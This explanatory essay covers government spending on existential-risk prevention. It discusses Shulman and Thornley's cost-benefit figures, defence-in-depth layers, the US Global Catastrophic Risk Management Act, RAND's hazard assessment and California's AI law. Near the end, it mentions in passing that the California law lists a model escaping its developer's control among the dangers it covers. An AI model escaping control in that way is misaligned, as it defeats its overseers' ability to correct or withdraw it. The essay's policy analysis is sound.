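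The paper says that its models don't by themselves support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom added that people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is more useful to ask how the people involved might improve the outcome.

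A vote would not remove the conflict between people with 10 years left to live and people with 60. If the majority chose to wait, many of the old and sick would die before the launch, and if it chose to launch, it would risk the lives of everyone who had voted against it. Children and future generations would have no vote.

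## Deciding how much governments should spend on prevention and recovery

The interests of living people and future generations also conflict when governments set budgets. Public money can make catastrophes less likely or help survivors recover, but it comes from taxpayers, and spending it this way may leave less for other services.

Longtermists usually argue for more spending because human extinction would prevent a vast number of future people from existing. Shulman and Thornley think this argument justifies too much, since it would also support imposing extreme sacrifices on everyone alive for a tiny cut in existential risk.

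Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. When the US Department of Transportation assesses safety rules, the lowest value it puts on a life is about $7 million. At that value, the cut would justify spending $700 trillion, or about six years of the world's economic output, on a change in risk that nobody could detect. Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against this kind of calculation, which applies to future lives a value that governments meant for present ones.

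A government that took the argument seriously could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. It could also build underground colonies whose residents would be permanently cut off from everyone else and trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could sustain such a policy. That is a strong reason to look for an argument that most voters could accept, though it doesn't refute the total view.

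### A 1% chance of dying within ten years

Their alternative is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. It starts with the size of the risk. In 2020, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these disasters is

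1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

If the risk is the same in every decade, that works out to about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and they expect fewer than 9 billion to be alive in the next ten years. A given American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in that time is therefore at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the figure to about 1%. They estimate that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

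The 17% could be too high or too low. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics include catastrophes that leave billions of people alive, but the calculation treats them all as killing at least 5 billion. It also assumes that a full-scale nuclear war would kill that many, which depends on the disputed estimates of soot. Shulman expects a milder nuclear winter than the studies cited in the paper predict, though he and his coauthor still expect billions of deaths.

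On the other hand, the 17% leaves out pandemics that kill 5 billion people but from which humanity recovers. Spreading the risk evenly over a century may also understate the danger from AI in this decade. Ord's 10% comes from a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it leads to catastrophe, and the 50% looks low after recent progress.

### What the programme would cost and save

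Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme for the United States. They build up its cost from earlier budgets and proposals.

| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, at the rate the Biden administration requested for 2023 | $176.4 billion |
| A national system that monitors water and sewage for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the treaty that bans biological weapons | $0.8 billion |
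| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

To be cautious, they round the total up to $400 billion. They assume that the programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, which means preventing a catastrophe in one of a thousand possible versions of the next ten years. They consider this a low bar, but that is a judgment they have no data to support.

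The next step is to put a price on the lives saved. Economists look at how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, or how much extra pay they demand to accept a slightly higher risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life. The U.S. Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

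Shulman and Thornley use the lowest figure, and they discount the benefits by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the spending came at the start and all the benefits at the end:

- 0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives saved
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The programme would therefore be worth more than its $400 billion cost. Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, so the case doesn't depend on future generations. With less cautious assumptions (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit would be about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

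A health economist might use a lower value, such as $100,000 for each year of life, which gives a benefit of $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, an older threshold that American researchers still often cite, the package as a whole would cost more than its benefits are worth, although Shulman and Thornley think many of its parts would still be worth funding.

### If the risk is lower

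The benefit here depends only on the 0.1-point cut, so replacing Ord's 17% with a lower estimate wouldn't change it. But a small risk is harder to cut by 0.1 points than a large one. A fairer test assumes that the programme removes the same fraction of the risk, whatever its size. A cut of 0.1 points from 1.85% removes about 5% of the risk, and a cut of 0.5 points removes about 27%. The next table gives the benefit per dollar of the $400 billion. The first column of results uses the cautious values for a life and for discounting, and the other two use $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

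| Risk of catastrophe per century | Removes 5% of the risk, cautious values | Removes 5%, standard values | Removes 27%, standard values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | $1.60 | $4.00 | $20 |
| 5% | $0.45 | $1.10 | $5.60 |
| 1% | $0.09 | $0.20 | $1.10 |

The table's lower rows are realistic, because anyone who accepts the superforecasters' figures of 9% for a catastrophe and 1% for extinction should put the chance of 5 billion deaths between the two. At 5%, the programme fails on cautious values and narrowly passes on standard ones. At 1%, it passes only if it removes more than a quarter of the risk.

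The case for the package is stronger when its parts are considered separately. Nearly 94% of its itemised cost is for biological risks, and smaller pandemics may justify that spending by themselves. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, cutting the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, while the biological measures cost about $30 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think such a cut is easily achievable, which is also a judgment, but one that people can at least check against past outbreaks.

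Only the remaining $20 billion would then have to be justified by the nuclear and AI measures. Using the cautious values, they would need to lower the chance of 5 billion deaths by about 0.003 percentage points over the decade. Even if the risk were as low as 1% per century, or about 0.1% per decade, they would need to reduce it by only 3%. This version of the argument is more convincing than the original because it doesn't depend on Ord's estimates. It also raises the question of whether the proposed budget is well divided, since AI accounts for more than half of Ord's combined risk but would receive about 3% of the money.

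### Who the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts only American lives. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of 5 billion deaths saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide, of which fewer than 4% are American. Shulman and Thornley therefore suggest that countries share the cost. A $1 trillion programme with the same effect would fail their cautious test for the United States alone but could be worthwhile for a group of countries.

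Like the person-affecting view, this method also gives hardly any weight to future people. If 9 billion people are alive, extinction counts as only 1.8 times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 5 billion, whatever happens to the survivors.

The omission matters most for refuges, which are large, well-stocked shelters where a few people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Suppose a refuge holds 10,000 Americans and has a 1% chance of saving all of them in the next decade. It saves 100 lives in expectation, worth $700 million at the lowest official value per life, which would justify spending about $70 million a year. That figure would be the same even if everyone who lived afterwards descended from the refuge's occupants.

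Shulman and Thornley would justify government spending on refuges by "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. This approach has precedents, such as the US Department of Justice counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. Charities could raise some of this, but many people may contribute only if everyone else does too.

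Shulman and Thornley say this sum would build extensive refuges, but they don't estimate the cost of a specific design. It is also unclear whether people would pay. Shulman and Thornley are encouraged by Schubert and colleagues' finding that more people consider extinction uniquely bad after being reminded of the long-term future. Agreeing with a survey statement is easier than paying a tax, though the difference may matter less when the tax is only $5.

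"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" claims that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. Many of the best measures against extinction also save present lives cheaply, so cost-benefit analysis would already support them, and each measure added after that tends to achieve less. For example, suppose a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping from a laboratory and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the chance of escape would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If early detection had already halved the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe, the same laboratory improvements would reduce the total risk by only 0.25 points.

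This makes it plausible that returns diminish, but doesn't show how steeply. Someone who holds the total view would also consider that last 0.25 points enormously valuable. Shulman and Thornley have a better argument for restraint: voters are more likely to trust longtermists who don't try to make them pay more than they want to. They ask longtermists to commit to this limit in both public politics and private lobbying. That partly answers Cremer and Kemp's complaint that a small group would decide which risks everyone else has to run.

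### Prevention, response and resilience

A government that has settled on a budget still has to divide it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from leading to extinction, either directly or after a collapse from which humanity never recovers. If c is the chance that a catastrophe happens, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, the chance of extinction is

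p = c × g × e

Halving c, g or e halves p, but the layers have different effects on survivable disasters. In the next table, c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5% before any improvement.

| Improvement | Catastrophe that stays limited | Global catastrophe with survivors | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Better prevention halves c | 9% | 0.95% | 0.05% |
| Better response halves g | 19% | 0.95% | 0.05% |
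| Better resilience halves e | 18% | 1.95% | 0.05% |

Prevention and response both reduce the chance of extinction and of a global catastrophe with survivors. Resilience in this sense reduces only the chance of extinction. It slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe with survivors, because some people live through disasters that would otherwise have killed everyone. Someone who cares only about extinction could support whichever of the three was cheapest to improve, while someone who cares mainly about people alive now would pay much more for prevention and response than for resilience.

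Some measures belong to more than one layer. Emergency food could keep billions of people alive during a nuclear winter and also make the survivors less likely to die out, so it counts as both response and resilience. Refuges are almost entirely resilience. Most measures against nuclear war are prevention, and they mainly avert survivable disasters. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5% and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley accept that this difference would probably lead a longtermist government to move some nuclear funding to AI and pandemics.

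To reduce extinction risk, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend working out which of the three probabilities is easiest to halve. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause global damage, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. When every layer can stop a risk, a large budget does best if it covers all three, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer run out, but a small budget may do better in just one.

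The kind of resilience that works also depends on the danger. An isolated refuge could protect people from a disease that travellers carry, and a self-sufficient one could also help when crops fail. Either refuge would be much less useful against a human or machine enemy that was looking for survivors. Beckstead doubted that extra shelters would add much even against disease or crop failure, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some protection.

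Whole countries face similar trade-offs. *No Place to Hide?* examines which parts of the world could best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and pandemics. Australia does well against the widest range, but the paper finds nowhere resilient to all seven, and even Australia would need continued trade and cooperation.

Spending on survivable disasters can also reduce extinction risk indirectly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes, to illustrate how one disaster can lead to another. An attack at another airport had diverted extra planes there, and the congestion kept pilots from using the usual taxiway. A pandemic or a war could similarly weaken the institutions that would have stopped the next disaster. *Extinction of the human species* also argues that a civilisation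 that deals well with survivable threats will have more resources, and more practice at cooperating, when it faces one that could kill everyone.

### What the US government has done

The main American law on the subject is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. As it appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which leaves out permanent collapse and tyranny. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no minimum number of deaths.

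The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress on these risks within a year and then every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. The department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must also develop a strategy for meeting Americans' basic needs in a catastrophe, including one that destroys several kinds of critical infrastructure for a long time. According to a note in the U.S. Code, FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year after it is added to federal plans. The Act's planning duties therefore mostly concern response and recovery within the United States.

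The department commissioned its first assessment from RAND. The report was due in December 2023 but was published around the end of October 2024, according to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), as the report was titled, covered six hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
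| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Asteroids and comets | One about 3 km across every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
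| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, limited on global effects |

The evidence is best for some of the least likely hazards. Over the Act's 30-year period, the asteroid figure implies a chance of about 0.0003% and the supervolcano figure about 0.2%. Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together give more than 5%. Willis and colleagues conclude that overall risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade, but they chose not to focus on probabilities, and their summary gives no combined estimate for the six hazards.

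Their caution is understandable, but an agency can't put "deeply uncertain" into a cost-benefit calculation. It could instead start with the cost, such as the $20 billion for nuclear and AI measures, calculate how much the spending would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile, and ask whether experts think that reduction is achievable. That would at least focus the disagreement on a specific figure.

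Willis and colleagues recommend more federally funded research, more international cooperation and regular risk assessments. They also recommend developing plans for risks where the evidence is adequate, and adapting planning to uncertainties that can't be resolved. Adapting to uncertainty is essential because a government that waited for good evidence would plan for asteroids long before AI or engineered diseases. For AI, they list ways to prevent or limit harm, such as human oversight and the ability to withdraw a system, but mark response and recovery as "not applicable" because the possible outcomes are too uncertain.

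There was no sign of an official follow-up by late 2026, and the Act doesn't require another report until the end of 2033, so a new assessment of AI could be years away. FEMA's future is also in doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) notes that President Trump has suggested dissolving the agency in its current form. A review council's final recommendations, issued in May 2026, would significantly change federal disaster aid if adopted. Bills in Congress range from making FEMA a cabinet-level agency to abolishing it.

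Some preparation continues at a smaller scale. FEMA's *FY 2025 Regional Catastrophic Preparedness Grant Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes grants to help state and local officials plan together for catastrophic incidents. Such plans could save many lives in a regional disaster, but they depend on help being available from outside the region.

AI laws use "catastrophic" for much smaller events. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies it to the risk that one of the most powerful AI models will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

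A low threshold makes sense in a law that tells companies which risks to manage, because regulators need to act long before billions of lives are in danger. But Shulman and Thornley's threshold for deaths is 100 million times higher, so AI could cause many catastrophes under California's definition without causing one large enough to be included in their calculation.
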